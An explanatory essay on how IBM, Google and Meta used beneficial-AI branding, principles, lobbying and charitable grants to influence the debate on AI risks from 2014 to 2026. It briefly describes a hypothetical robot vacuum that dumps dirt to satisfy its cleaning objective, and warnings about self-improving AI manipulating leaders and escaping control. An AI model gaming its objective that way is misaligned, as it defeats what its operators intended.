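# How Companies Have Used the Promise of Beneficial AI to Influence the Debate About Its Risks

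## What is beneficial-AI branding, and what risk debate does it enter?

Beneficial-AI branding is the communication, partnerships and funding through which a company presents its artificial intelligence as good for society. A company advertises a chatbot to sell it, but when it pays for a film about human connection or funds a charity's use of machine learning, it also makes a claim about AI in general and about who should build it. Large AI companies have made such claims since the mid-2010s. Over the same period, researchers, journalists, campaigners and politicians have argued over whether AI is dangerous. This risk debate covers problems ranging from biased software, surveillance and lost jobs to the possibility that people lose control of advanced machines, and what to do about them.

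The branding takes several forms, the most familiar of which is advertising. In July 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, released a film with the line "The future is for everyone". Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) describes the film as part of a wider paid campaign. Companies also publish principles. Google's 2018 list begins with "Be socially beneficial", and the company also published the list in a document, *AI Principles*, subtitled "Objectives for building beneficial AI". Such lists are self-regulation, meaning rules that a company or industry sets for itself and enforces, if at all, without the law.

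Companies and the United Nations also use the label "AI for good" to promote charitable projects that apply AI to social or environmental problems. *After Its Tough Year in A.I., Google Is Giving $25 Million* (Detrick, 2018) mentions the use of Google's technology to detect child sexual abuse and to plot the migration of whales. Google received 2,602 applications from 119 countries for the $25 million in grants and chose 20 organisations to share the money. Finally, companies jointly found or fund standing organisations called consortia. *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016) introduced one founded by Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

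### The risk debate from 2014 to 2026

The present debate began with warnings about the control of AI. In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They argued that no physical law stops a machine from computing better than a human brain, and that a machine of superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design until it was inventing faster than human researchers and manipulating human leaders. They wrote that AI's effects depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can. They complained that almost nobody outside a handful of non-profit institutes was studying the problem.

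Eight months later, in January 2015, many of the people building the technology signed an open letter expressing a milder version of the same concern. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) asked for more research on making AI systems do what people want. Its signatories came to include the three founders of DeepMind, Facebook's Yann LeCun, IBM's Guruduth Banavar and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Elon Musk, who also signed, gave $10 million for research grants to carry out the letter's proposals, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

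From 2016, the debate focused more on harms that were already occurring. For *Machine Bias*, ProPublica reporters examined COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. They found that it was wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, but Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have received a high-risk score as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the analysis and declined to share its own calculations, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*. Two years later, Google employees clashed with management over surveillance, protesting against Project Maven, which applied AI to video from military drones. Digital Trends reported that Google had agreed not to renew the contract. Google then published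 its principles, which included pledges against building weapons and against surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

The fear about control came back in May 2023, this time with support from company chiefs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) contained a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the statement, but Meta's leaders did not. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023).

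By 2026 the two sides disagreed more sharply. The Future of Life Institute, which had asked only for research in 2015, had collected more than 134,000 signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it. Huang, who had signed the 2015 letter, was calling the darkest predictions "complete nonsense", according to The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg launches an AI-optimism campaign, and a jab at the doomers*. Engadget's *Meta's pro-AI ad campaign is conspicuously light on AI* reported that a Meta spokesperson described the company's July film as the start of an effort to answer "AI doomers". The American public had become more worried. In a Pew Research survey that August, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність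 людей* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the American polls.

### Two uses of "beneficial AI"

The phrase "beneficial AI" comes at least as much from people who warned about AI's risks as from the companies. The 2015 letter grew out of a private meeting, described in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), held to find research that would maximise AI's benefits "while avoiding pitfalls". In one session, participants discussed whether an "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement that Hawking and his co-authors described, was science or fiction. The next conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, was called "Beneficial AI 2017". Its participants drew up the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The first principle sets "beneficial intelligence" as the goal of research, and the twenty-first calls for planning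 against catastrophic and existential risks.

These researchers used "beneficial" to name an unsolved problem. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) explains why it is hard. An engineer who verifies a system proves that it will meet certain requirements if its environment meets certain assumptions. Even with a valid proof, the system can do harm if the assumptions are false or the requirements are wrong. The paper gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container onto the floor, it will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt, which satisfies the requirement. Nobody can prove that a requirement is the right one, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

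Russell calls his proposed remedy "provably beneficial AI". The machine's goal is to help people get what they prefer, rather than to pursue a fixed objective. It starts out uncertain what people prefer, which gives it a reason to defer to them and ask permission before acting. Russell made the case for this approach at the United Nations' AI for Good summit in 2020, where he told the audience that nobody knows how to define "good" as an objective for today's kind of AI system, according to AI for Good's *Is 'provably beneficial' AI possible?*

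In its principles, Google uses the same vocabulary for a judgement it makes about each application. It undertakes to proceed where "we believe" the likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks. "Beneficial AI" can therefore refer to a property that researchers had not learned to guarantee or to a standard that a company considers itself able to apply today. A reader who knows the Asilomar principles and sees the term in a corporate document could easily mistake the company's standard for that property.

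The researchers who used the phrase "beneficial AI" and the company figures who adopted it were often the same people, though, so it would be too simple to say that companies took it over for cover. Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft sat on the organising committee for the Puerto Rico conference and later co-chaired the Partnership on AI. Risk researchers in those years also wanted companies to talk this way. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) called the new consortium "exciting" in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*.

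### How a claim of benefit can bear on a claim of risk

Claims of benefit and claims of risk can both be true. In his short essay *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then head of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, predicted great gains for health and climate research and also warned of black-box systems that nobody could fully predict. A program that finds early cancers does not show whether a far more capable system would obey its operators, and a biased court program does not make the cancer program any less useful. The benefits and harms may also fall on different people or arrive decades apart.

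A true claim of benefit can still change how people argue about risk in three ways. One is by drawing attention elsewhere. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google to fund AI 'social good' projects with $25M in grants* (2018), Google announced the grants in October 2018, when fears about AI's effects were growing. Detrick described them as the latest in a string of efforts to repair the company's reputation in AI. Newspapers have limited space, and readers limited patience, for stories about Google and AI, so a story about whale migration can displace an unrelated one about drone footage. The timing is only suggestive, since a company criticized for its use of AI might also sincerely decide to do some good with it.

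A benefit claim can also present a harm as a technical fault that the next version will fix. Some harms are technical faults, but the COMPAS dispute involved two conflicting standards of fairness, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 defendants, 500 people in the first will reoffend and 250 in the second. In each group, a risk score flags 60% of the future reoffenders as high-risk, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. The score is fair by that standard. But it flags 500 people in the first group and is wrong about 200 of them, which is 40% of those who would not reoffend. In the second group, it flags 250 and is wrong about 100, or 13% of those who would not reoffend, so the score is unfair if judged by how often it wrongly flags such people.

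*Fair prediction with disparate impact* sets out the real version of the conflict: *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) contrasts ProPublica's result with studies that applied the usual test for predictive bias to COMPAS and found none by race. Better engineering would shrink the errors. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect, however, somebody has to choose which equality matters, or decide that courts should not use such scores. Researchers writing in The Washington Post (2016) called this a "subtle ethical question". A promise to remove the bias skips it. (Google's principles, to the company's credit, concede that telling fair from unfair bias is not simple and differs between societies.)

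The third way is to argue that restricting AI does harm because it postpones AI's benefits. IBM made this argument in a letter to Congress, but it did not originate with companies. Russell and colleagues also used it. They observed that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, the makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes, and that bad liability rules could keep a life-saving product off the road. The White House made a careful version of the argument in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which advised policymakers to reconsider rules that slow "beneficial innovations" if they could ease them without reducing safety or fairness.

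Suppose a rule delays a technology by *D* years, the technology would bring benefits worth *B* a year, and the rule lowers the probability of some harm of size *H* by an amount *p*. The delay is justified if *p* × *H* is greater than *B* × *D*. People who accept this formula can still disagree about every term in it. For road deaths, *B* is fairly easy to estimate. For loss of control, *p* is close to guesswork, and *H* may be the whole human future, which no later benefit would restore. The side whose quantity can be counted therefore sounds more rigorous. *D* may also be smaller than companies suppose, or even negative. Russell and colleagues quoted two computer scientists, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who expected society to reject autonomous systems unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. If they were right, a good safety rule brings the benefits sooner.

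The companies have a reasonable case. Many of the benefits are real, and even Russell, who is not a promoter of AI, told the 2020 summit about AI that detects illegal fishing and helps to predict famines. Some of the fears may be mistaken, and if Huang thinks they are, he doesn't help the public by keeping quiet. Firms also know things about their systems that outsiders do not. A company's claim can be true even when the company benefits from it, and a free society lets both companies and their critics argue for their views. The existence of the branding therefore proves very little. The important questions are whether it changed anything and whether the views it displaced were better founded than the ones that replaced them.

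### Testing for influence

A claim that branding influenced the risk debate has four parts, each of which needs its own evidence: the company sent a message, somebody's beliefs changed, somebody made a different decision (such as a vote on a bill or a grant to one project over another), and the message caused these changes.

Meta's film easily clears the first step. The Pew figures are discouraging for the company at the second, because concern rose over five years in which the industry worked hard to promote optimism. But concern might have risen further without that effort, and we can't tell from a national trend whether it would have. Finding out would take a comparison, ideally an experiment that shows the film to some people at random and not to others. It is similarly hard to tell what influenced a company's decision. Google published its principles and dropped Project Maven within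 the same short period, so an observer who knew only those two facts might credit the principles, but staff had protested before either happened.

Influence can also skip a step, as when a lobbyist wins over a legislator whose voters never saw an advertisement. A company may also fund researchers who already lean towards conclusions that suit it, without asking anyone to change a result. This practice, called industrial selection, can shift a field's research agenda, the questions its members treat as worth studying and funding, even if no one in the field changes their mind.

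Outsiders can seldom establish a company's intent, and critics have attributed the same motive to opposite messages. When company chiefs signed the extinction statement, the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) quoted its columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served Altman's marketing strategy. J.B. Branch's *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz* (2026) treated the industry's turn to reassurance as public relations too. Either critic may be right, but if alarm and optimism both count as signs of salesmanship, we can't infer the motive from either message. We would need executives' internal memos and emails. Historians have such documents for the tobacco industry because lawsuits forced their release, but for AI companies they mostly have public statements and suggestive timing.

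Critics can make some charges against companies without proving motive. Regulatory capture means that rules serve the regulated industry at the public's expense, which can happen through honest persuasion. Ethics washing is harder to prove because it means using talk of ethics to gain reputation or avoid regulation without accepting real limits on conduct, and "using" implies a purpose. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, stresses that outsiders can verify little of what companies claim about their technology. The paper also gives the example of a firm that publishes an ethics pledge but has no policy, board or audits to support it. Outsiders can sometimes find out whether these exist, and their absence counts against the company whatever its executives intended.

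## How did IBM present AI to the public and to lawmakers?

IBM is a good place to start looking for such influence because its executives put their case in writing many times between 2015 and 2025. The company also had a large financial stake in AI. By mid-2016, its revenue had fallen for 16 consecutive quarters (Fortune, 2016), and its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, was counting on "cognitive computing", the company's name for applied AI, to end the decline.

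IBM first used the name Watson for a question-answering system that beat two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It then gave the name to a whole range of business software. According to AIwire (2015), IBM ran an eight-page insert in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal in October 2015 to promote a new Cognitive Business unit, whose 2,000 staff would help companies use Watson.

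### Why IBM avoided the words "artificial intelligence"

At Davos in January 2017, Rometty told the interviewer Fareed Zakaria that she didn't like the word AI because it "said replacement of people" and carried baggage, according to TechTalks' *What Ginni Rometty teaches us about the true meaning of AI* (2018). IBM's researchers similarly wrote in a company profile, CRA's *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, that Hollywood had co-opted artificial intelligence and the media had mischaracterized it. IBM preferred "augmented intelligence", meaning systems that extend human expertise and do not try to replicate all of human intelligence.

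IBM staff liked to use the example of a doctor to illustrate the difference between artificial intelligence and cognitive systems. According to VDC Research's report on a day of company presentations, they said an artificial intelligence would tell the doctor which treatment to give, whereas a cognitive system would supply information and leave the doctor to decide. But the same software could do either job. Who makes the final decision depends on the hospital's rules and on how often a busy doctor overrules the software. "Augmented" therefore described how IBM hoped its customers would use the product.

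The word also suggested that workers had little to fear, but a tool that augments workers can still reduce the number of jobs. Suppose a translation agency employs 100 people who each translate 10 pages a day, and a new tool lets each of them translate 20. If lower prices raise demand by half, to 1,500 pages a day, the agency needs only 75 translators, and the other 25 lose their jobs. If demand triples instead, the agency needs 150. Whatever the technology is called, its effect on jobs depends on whether demand grows faster than output per worker.

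IBM presented its product as one that by nature assists workers rather than replacing them, but Frank Pasquale, a law professor, treated this as a choice for lawmakers and thought the law might be needed to ensure it. In a comment published in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he distinguished software that replaces human labour from software that assists it. He argued that rules on professional licensing and medical reimbursement could steer hospitals towards software that assists.

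### The White House submission, Banavar's paper and the principles

IBM's 2,000-word essay was one of 161 responses to the same White House request. In its closing section, which WRAL TechWire reprinted, IBM told officials that AI's benefits "far outweigh its risks" and that the risks people had identified were "often overstated" and in any case manageable. IBM wrote that AI might displace jobs to other activities, but "it does not replace them". The company also urged policymakers to make cognitive computing, a term it was using to sell software, "the main thrust to AI policy".

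Guruduth Banavar, the IBM research executive who had signed the 2015 open letter on AI safety, submitted the essay. He wrote more frankly that September in *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems*, conceding that nobody yet knew which values machines should follow or how to build them in. Engineers could write fixed rules, which are easy to control but cope badly with uncertainty, or let a system infer people's values from their behaviour, though it may misinterpret that behaviour or learn from skewed examples. He proposed combining the two methods. He also wanted an ethics adviser to assess products during development and engineers to keep testing systems after release because separate systems can behave unexpectedly when combined. Much of this could have been said at the Puerto Rico conference.

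Banavar was less careful in the same paper's box of "myths". On jobs, he quoted the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as saying new technology had historically raised total employment. That is good evidence about past technologies and about totals, but it offers little reassurance to a worker whose trade disappears. He defined artificial general intelligence as an autonomous, self-aware system with all human abilities, "including consciousness", and judged it too remote to contemplate. This definition makes the worry easier to dismiss than it should be. Russell's dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner does the wrong thing without being conscious, and a more capable machine could too.

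By December, IBM was expressing less doubt. In *What it Will Take for Us to Trust AI*, a magazine article for business readers, Banavar (2016) wrote that giving AI systems ethical values was "not as difficult as it sounds", since ethics and algorithms both consist of rules, and that delay was "not an option". He still called bias the most urgent problem, wanted systems to explain their conclusions, and pointed to IBM's work with its rivals in the Partnership on AI. All of the article's simplifications favored IBM, though some simplification is normal in a magazine.

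Rometty presented the company's principles at Davos the following month. In *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*, IBM promised to build AI that augments people, to disclose when it uses AI and how it trains its systems, and to help workers learn new skills. It called these principles purpose, transparency and skills. Under "purpose", IBM also predicted that cognitive systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency" and would stay within human control. It said this prediction rested on science but gave no argument for it. Consciousness and agency are separate matters, and people who worried about control in 2017 were worried about agency.

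IBM published a later version of the principles while Rometty was still chief executive. This version leaves out the prediction and adds, in the section on augmenting people, that IBM does not believe taxing automation is an effective substitute for investing in workers.

### David Kenny's letter to Congress

David Kenny, the senior vice president in charge of Watson, had already taken that position in an open letter to Congress. The letter was dated 27 June 2017, the day before he attended the first briefing of the new congressional AI Caucus. Gizmodo's hostile article *IBM Is Clueless About AI Risks* quotes it at length.

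Kenny began with the "fearful prophets" who foresaw mass unemployment or an AI "overlord". He replied that people who "actually do the science of machine intelligence" understand that the technology doesn't support such fears. This appeal to expertise fails because the experts disagreed. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, told Gizmodo that the prophets included Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky on the control of machines, and the economists Robert Shiller, Paul Krugman and Larry Summers on jobs. Their names don't prove that either fear is sound, but they show that people can know the field, or the economics, and still be afraid. Putting both fears in one sentence also helped Kenny, because it made a mainstream question about employment look less serious.

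Kenny wrote that the "real disaster" would be "abandoning or inhibiting cognitive technology before its full potential can be realized". He said society is harmed every day by not knowing what is wrong with a patient, where to find natural resources or where economic risks lie. Banavar had used nearly the same words six months earlier, so this was evidently a company line. Kenny described the harm that delay would cause but did not mention any harm it might prevent.

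In response, Russell compared AI to nuclear power. He argued that an engineer who studies meltdowns and designs fail-safe systems is helping the industry, and that Chernobyl did it far more damage than any warning could have. This is a strong reply to the letter, but Russell went too far when he said that in IBM's view "we should hide the risks and not study methods to prevent them". Banavar's paper had described an internal ethics board, a research programme on ethics and new methods of testing, but Kenny mentioned little of the uncertainty that made such work necessary.

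Kenny told Congress to "abandon any notion of taxing automation" and called the tax and a universal basic income "short term cop-outs". He thought the underlying problem was a shortage of people with the skills to work alongside AI, and he wanted schools and employers to value skills over degrees. To address this shortage, IBM had developed P-TECH, a type of school in which students earn a high school diploma and a free two-year degree. By 2020 it counted 220 such schools with 150,000 students. But a government has to pay for retraining somehow, so training isn't an alternative to taxation. A tax on automation would also have made IBM's products more expensive for its customers.

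In the best part of the letter, Kenny wrote that people "have a right to ask how an intelligent system suggests certain decisions" and that the industry had a responsibility to answer, especially in health care, banking and cybersecurity. IBM hoped to sell to businesses in those fields, and they already had to justify decisions to regulators, so the principle suited the company. It was also a real concession to critics of black-box software, and more specific than most companies' concessions in 2017.

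Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, thought the letter "reads more like a corporate press release". He picked out Kenny's assurance that critical decisions require human judgement and that AI does not change this. Tallinn agreed that this would be true if things went well, but he pointed out that somebody would first have to work out how to make an increasingly autonomous system stop and hand back control when such a decision comes up. Kenny had assumed a solution to this problem, which Tallinn was working on.

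Francesca Rossi defended Kenny. She called his approach ethical and practical, said that uninformed people "and some who should know better" were raising unfounded fears, and warned that those fears could lead to rules that stifle responsible innovation. Gizmodo introduced her only as a computer science professor at the University of Padova, but she had also worked at IBM Research since 2015. Readers who took her for an independent academic would have given her support more weight than it deserved. Her job at IBM does not make her wrong or insincere, and she was a serious researcher on AI and ethics before IBM hired her.

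### What Watson did for cancer patients

Kenny's first example of the daily price was "not knowing what's wrong with a patient", so the strength of his argument depended partly on how well Watson could help. At Davos in January, Rometty had said that by the end of 2017 Watson "will have figured out what causes 80% of cancers in the world", according to Kuo, in *An Insight, An Idea with Ginni Rometty*. (She may have meant that IBM would train it on the types that make up 80% of cases, which is a much smaller claim.) She also described a trial at the University of North Carolina in which Watson and a panel of cancer specialists reviewed the same 1,000 cases. They agreed on nearly all of them, and in 30% Watson found something the panel had missed. The result is promising, but it doesn't show how many patients Watson helped, because a finding helps a patient only if it leads to a treatment that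 works.

Watson's actual record was more modest. MD Anderson, a leading cancer hospital in Texas, had been using Watson in its "Moon Shots" mission to eliminate cancer, as Scientific American reported, but withdrew in early 2017. On the day of the caucus briefing, Darrow (2017), in *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?*, described customers who had expected a product and found a set of technologies that they would have to put together themselves. By then, IBM had trained Watson on six types of cancer and planned to add eight more that year. A spokeswoman told Darrow that no serious person could deny that it was making progress.

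In July 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM slides from the summer of 2017, the same summer as Kenny's letter. According to the slides, company specialists and customers had found unsafe and incorrect advice from Watson for Oncology, the product that recommended cancer treatments. Its trainers had relied heavily on a small number of invented patients instead of real ones. IBM responded that it had improved the product since. Rometty told Fortune (2019) that "We never overpromised" on Watson, though she allowed that the world had been "mesmerized" by the idea.

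This undermines Kenny's argument that delay harms patients. If a tool's advice is sometimes unsafe, a delay for testing may save more patients than it harms. AI may still be able to help cancer patients, and Kenny may not have known about the slides. But regulation wasn't the main thing holding Watson back. An article in MIT's Technology Review, which Darrow summarises, blamed the shortage of good medical data, so hospitals would still have been waiting even if Congress had followed every recommendation in Kenny's letter.

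### The withdrawal from facial recognition

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, Rometty's successor, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five Democratic members of Congress that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. In the letter, IBM (2020) opposed the use of any vendor's facial recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling and called for a national debate on whether the police should use the technology. Krishna also wanted vendors and users to test law-enforcement AI for bias, and the tests to be audited and reported. In *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, Meyer (2020) judged this the boldest step a big technology firm had yet taken against discriminatory uses of facial recognition.

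IBM's 2020 promise to stop selling general purpose facial recognition counts against a charge of ethics washing, since the company accepted a limit on what it would sell. It is less clear how much IBM gave up. The words "general purpose" left it free to build facial recognition for particular clients, and in 2023 The Verge reported that it had signed a contract with the British government for a biometrics system that included face matching. IBM said that the system was not for mass surveillance and that the contract was consistent with its promise. The contract did fit the wording of IBM's letter, but many people who applauded the promise in 2020 had probably understood it more broadly.

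### From "precision regulation" to a "permissive regulatory regime"

In May 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject again, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery (2023), told a Senate committee that questions about bias, misinformation and misuse were "the right questions". She asked for "precision regulation", by which IBM meant rules for particular uses of AI according to their risk, and few rules for the technology itself. She compared AI to a wrench. People use wrenches to build both desks and aeroplanes, and the law is strict about aeroplanes but not about wrenches. She said companies should have to assess the impact of their systems for high-risk uses.

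Comparing AI to a tool such as a wrench works well for a program that sorts job applications. It works less well for a general-purpose model, which can do things its owner hasn't thought of. If a model's capabilities are dangerous no matter who uses it, rules about its uses will address the danger too late or not at all. A company that sells AI tools to other businesses also has an interest in regulating uses rather than models, since this puts more of the burden on its customers. The approach is still defensible, because regulators understand medicine and lending better than software, and a rule for every model would burden thousands of harmless applications.

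Montgomery also signed the company's advice to the Trump administration on 28 February 2025. IBM's *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) keeps the basic idea of regulating uses according to risk, but with lighter demands. IBM now wanted impact assessments to be voluntary, and it opposed mandatory third-party audits. It asked for a federal law to override state AI laws, many of which it expected to "wreak havoc on America's domestic AI industry". Montgomery wrote that a "permissive regulatory regime" would ensure an "American Golden Age" of innovation and prosperity. The company still supported telling people when they are dealing with AI and disclosing what data went into a model.

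IBM also applied very different standards of proof to the benefits and risks of openly released models. It called the benefits "overwhelmingly evident" and any conclusion about managing the risks "necessarily premature". It said that rules for the most general models might be justified "at some point", but that the consequences of getting them wrong were too serious to try untested solutions. The same argument could be made against the models themselves. IBM, which had helped to found the AI Alliance to promote open AI, may well have believed all this. But in less than two years it had also moved from favoring required assessments to favoring voluntary ones, while the government it was addressing went from considering regulation to disliking it.

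### Did any of it change what Congress did?

IBM's message certainly reached lawmakers, but there is much less evidence that it influenced them. John Delaney and Pete Olson had founded the AI Caucus in May 2017, a month before Kenny's letter, mainly to show colleagues that the technology wasn't evil, according to Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction*. Kenny was talking to people who already largely agreed with him. But Delaney did not side with him on the robot tax, the issue on which Kenny asked for the most. Referring to the tax, Delaney told reporters that a government that expects a lot of disruption will need revenue to manage it, though he thought wage support for some jobs might be more realistic in the short term.

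IBM's influence on the White House's October 2016 report is equally hard to establish. The report's advice on easing rules would have suited IBM, but it also recommended research on AI's longer-term capabilities and how to manage the challenges they bring. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Both organisations had submitted comments and could find some of their own views in the report, but officials may have reached either conclusion without their help.

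Other organisations besides IBM also sought to reassure officials about AI. Google told the same White House inquiry that much discussion of machine learning was speculative and focused on "theoretical edge cases". The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted officials to dispel "alarmist myths" about unemployment and extinction, as FedScoop's *Experts* reported. In December 2017 IBM's Dario Gil (2017) testified before a Senate subcommittee on AI. BSA, a software trade group with IBM among its members, assured senators that the AI on the market was nothing like the sinister robots in movies. If a senator was reassured, nobody could tell which of these organisations was responsible. Better evidence of IBM's influence would be a draft bill that changed after a meeting with IBM, or a written explanation from a legislator's staff of why they had dropped a clause.

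Congress has not taxed automation. Kenny wanted this outcome, but one would expect it anyway, since Congress rarely passes new taxes on business. More recently, the Texas congressman Greg Casar has proposed in The American Prospect a tax on AI based on both the text a model processes and the computing power it uses, with the money going to a jobs programme. Advisor Perspectives' *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026), which opposes such taxes, reported that they were gaining support by May 2026. It argued, much as IBM had, that productivity makes higher living standards possible and that nobody should try to stop technological change. Unlike Kenny, it predicted that many jobs would disappear entirely.

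## What has Google's AI-for-good work achieved, and what has it done for Google?

Google used projects, some of which outsiders can check, to make a case for AI similar to the one IBM made mostly in letters, essays and testimony. Google's AI for Social Good programme, launched in October 2018, combined research by its own staff with grants to charities, universities and other organisations that wanted to use AI.

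The grants began with the AI Impact Challenge, whose 20 winners shared $25 million. Google judged the proposals on their feasibility, potential benefit, ability to grow and responsible use of AI. Forty percent of the applicants had never worked with AI. Each winner received roughly $500,000 to $2 million, according to VentureBeat (2019). *Accelerating social good with artificial intelligence*, Google's own review of the challenge, explains that the winners also got coaching from the company's engineers and credit for Google Cloud, which rents out computing power.

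Google repeated the formula several times. Devex's *Google awards $25M for AI projects to achieve global development goals* describes a second $25 million, spread over three years and 15 projects. One grant of $1.4 million went to Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, to improve its text-message service for mothers. A €15 million European fund paid for AI training, with courses Google helped to design, and a separate organisation, the Centre for Public Impact, invited applications. A further $30 million, described in *Meet the Google.org Impact Challenge*, supports groups that help governments use AI in public services. These later rounds are closer to Google's business than the work on whale migration was, since people trained on its courses and governments that adopt AI may become its customers. The rounds may also have funded what the recipients most needed.

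### Did Project Maven cause the programme?

In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Project Maven, its drone-footage work for the Pentagon. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract, and three weeks later it announced the grant competition. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, presented the competition as a companion to the AI principles Google had published that summer, according to AI Business (2018).

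This order of events fits the theory that Google wanted to repair its reputation, but there are other possible explanations. Brigitte Hoyer Gosselink of Google.org, the company's charitable arm, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2018) that Google.org had always funded new technology for social problems and that the challenge was "a next page in that book". Google may also have been responding to competitors. Dosu (2018) noted in *Google's AI Impact Challenge sets aside $25 million for social good projects* that Google was following Microsoft and Amazon. In 2017, before the protest at Google, Microsoft had started AI for Earth, which gave environmental projects grants and cloud computing, so a large AI company could evidently start such a program without a staff revolt.

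The protest may still have affected the programme's size, its date or how heavily Google promoted it. A budget or plan written before April 2018 would help settle this. Whatever Google's motive, a charity can do the same work with a $1 million grant.

### How Google forecasts floods

Flood forecasting is the strongest example of Google's AI-for-good work because researchers have tested both the forecasts and what happens when people receive them. Google began in India, where it worked with the government's Central Water Commission to collect better data on water levels and improve flood alerts, according to Fortune (2020).

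Hydrologists normally tune a forecasting model to each river, using years of measurements from gauges in the water. Only a few percent of the world's river basins have gauges, and poor countries tend to have the shortest records. Google's researchers instead trained a single model on 5,680 gauges around the world. They wanted it to learn how weather, terrain and geology together determine a river's flow, so that it could make predictions for rivers without gauges.

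The model uses a long short-term memory network, a kind of neural network that processes data in order and keeps a running summary. This suits rivers because a storm does more damage when the soil is already wet. The network first processes a year of daily weather for a river basin, including rain, snowfall and temperature, along with fixed facts about the land. A second network combines the resulting summary with the weather forecast for the coming week to produce a range of possible flows and their probabilities for each day.

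To test the model on rivers outside its training data, the researchers split the gauges into ten groups and predicted the flows in each group using a version trained on the other nine. They also tested it on different years from those used in training. They compared the results with GloFAS, the global flood system of the European Union's Copernicus emergency service. GloFAS had an advantage because its engineers had tuned it to some of the rivers in the test.

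Google's model still did better. For floods of a size expected about once every one, two or five years, its five-day-ahead forecasts were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates, or more reliable. In same-day comparisons, it beat GloFAS at 70% of gauges for two-year floods. For ten-year floods, it beat GloFAS at 49% of gauges and at least matched it at 76%.

But both systems make many errors. The researchers scored them with 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision (*P*) is the share of predicted floods that happen and recall (*R*) is the share of actual floods that the system predicts. A perfect forecaster would score 1. For five-year floods, Google's model averaged 0.46 in the southwest Pacific, its best region, and 0.21 in South America, its worst. GloFAS ranged from 0.32 in Europe to 0.15 in South America. If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.21 means that about four in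 five predicted floods don't occur as predicted, and that the system fails to predict the same share of actual floods. The test was strict, since a prediction counted only if the river crossed the threshold within two days of the forecast date. Even so, people in badly forecast basins would be right to treat alerts with some suspicion.

### Did the warnings reduce losses?

Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) puts the reach of its flood forecasts at more than two billion people in around 150 countries. That figure counts everyone who lives in the areas covered, many of whom have never seen a forecast. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google executives, provides a better measure of use, reporting that more than 33 million users viewed Google's flood alerts in 2024.

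Even an accurate flood forecast can't help people who don't receive it. In the Indian state of Bihar, Jogender Yadav got no warning before his village flooded in 2022. "The river herself tells us when she is coming," he told researchers, according to Yale University's *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems*. In a 2019 survey of 81 flood-affected villages in Bihar, only about one in five respondents used a smartphone, according to J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*.

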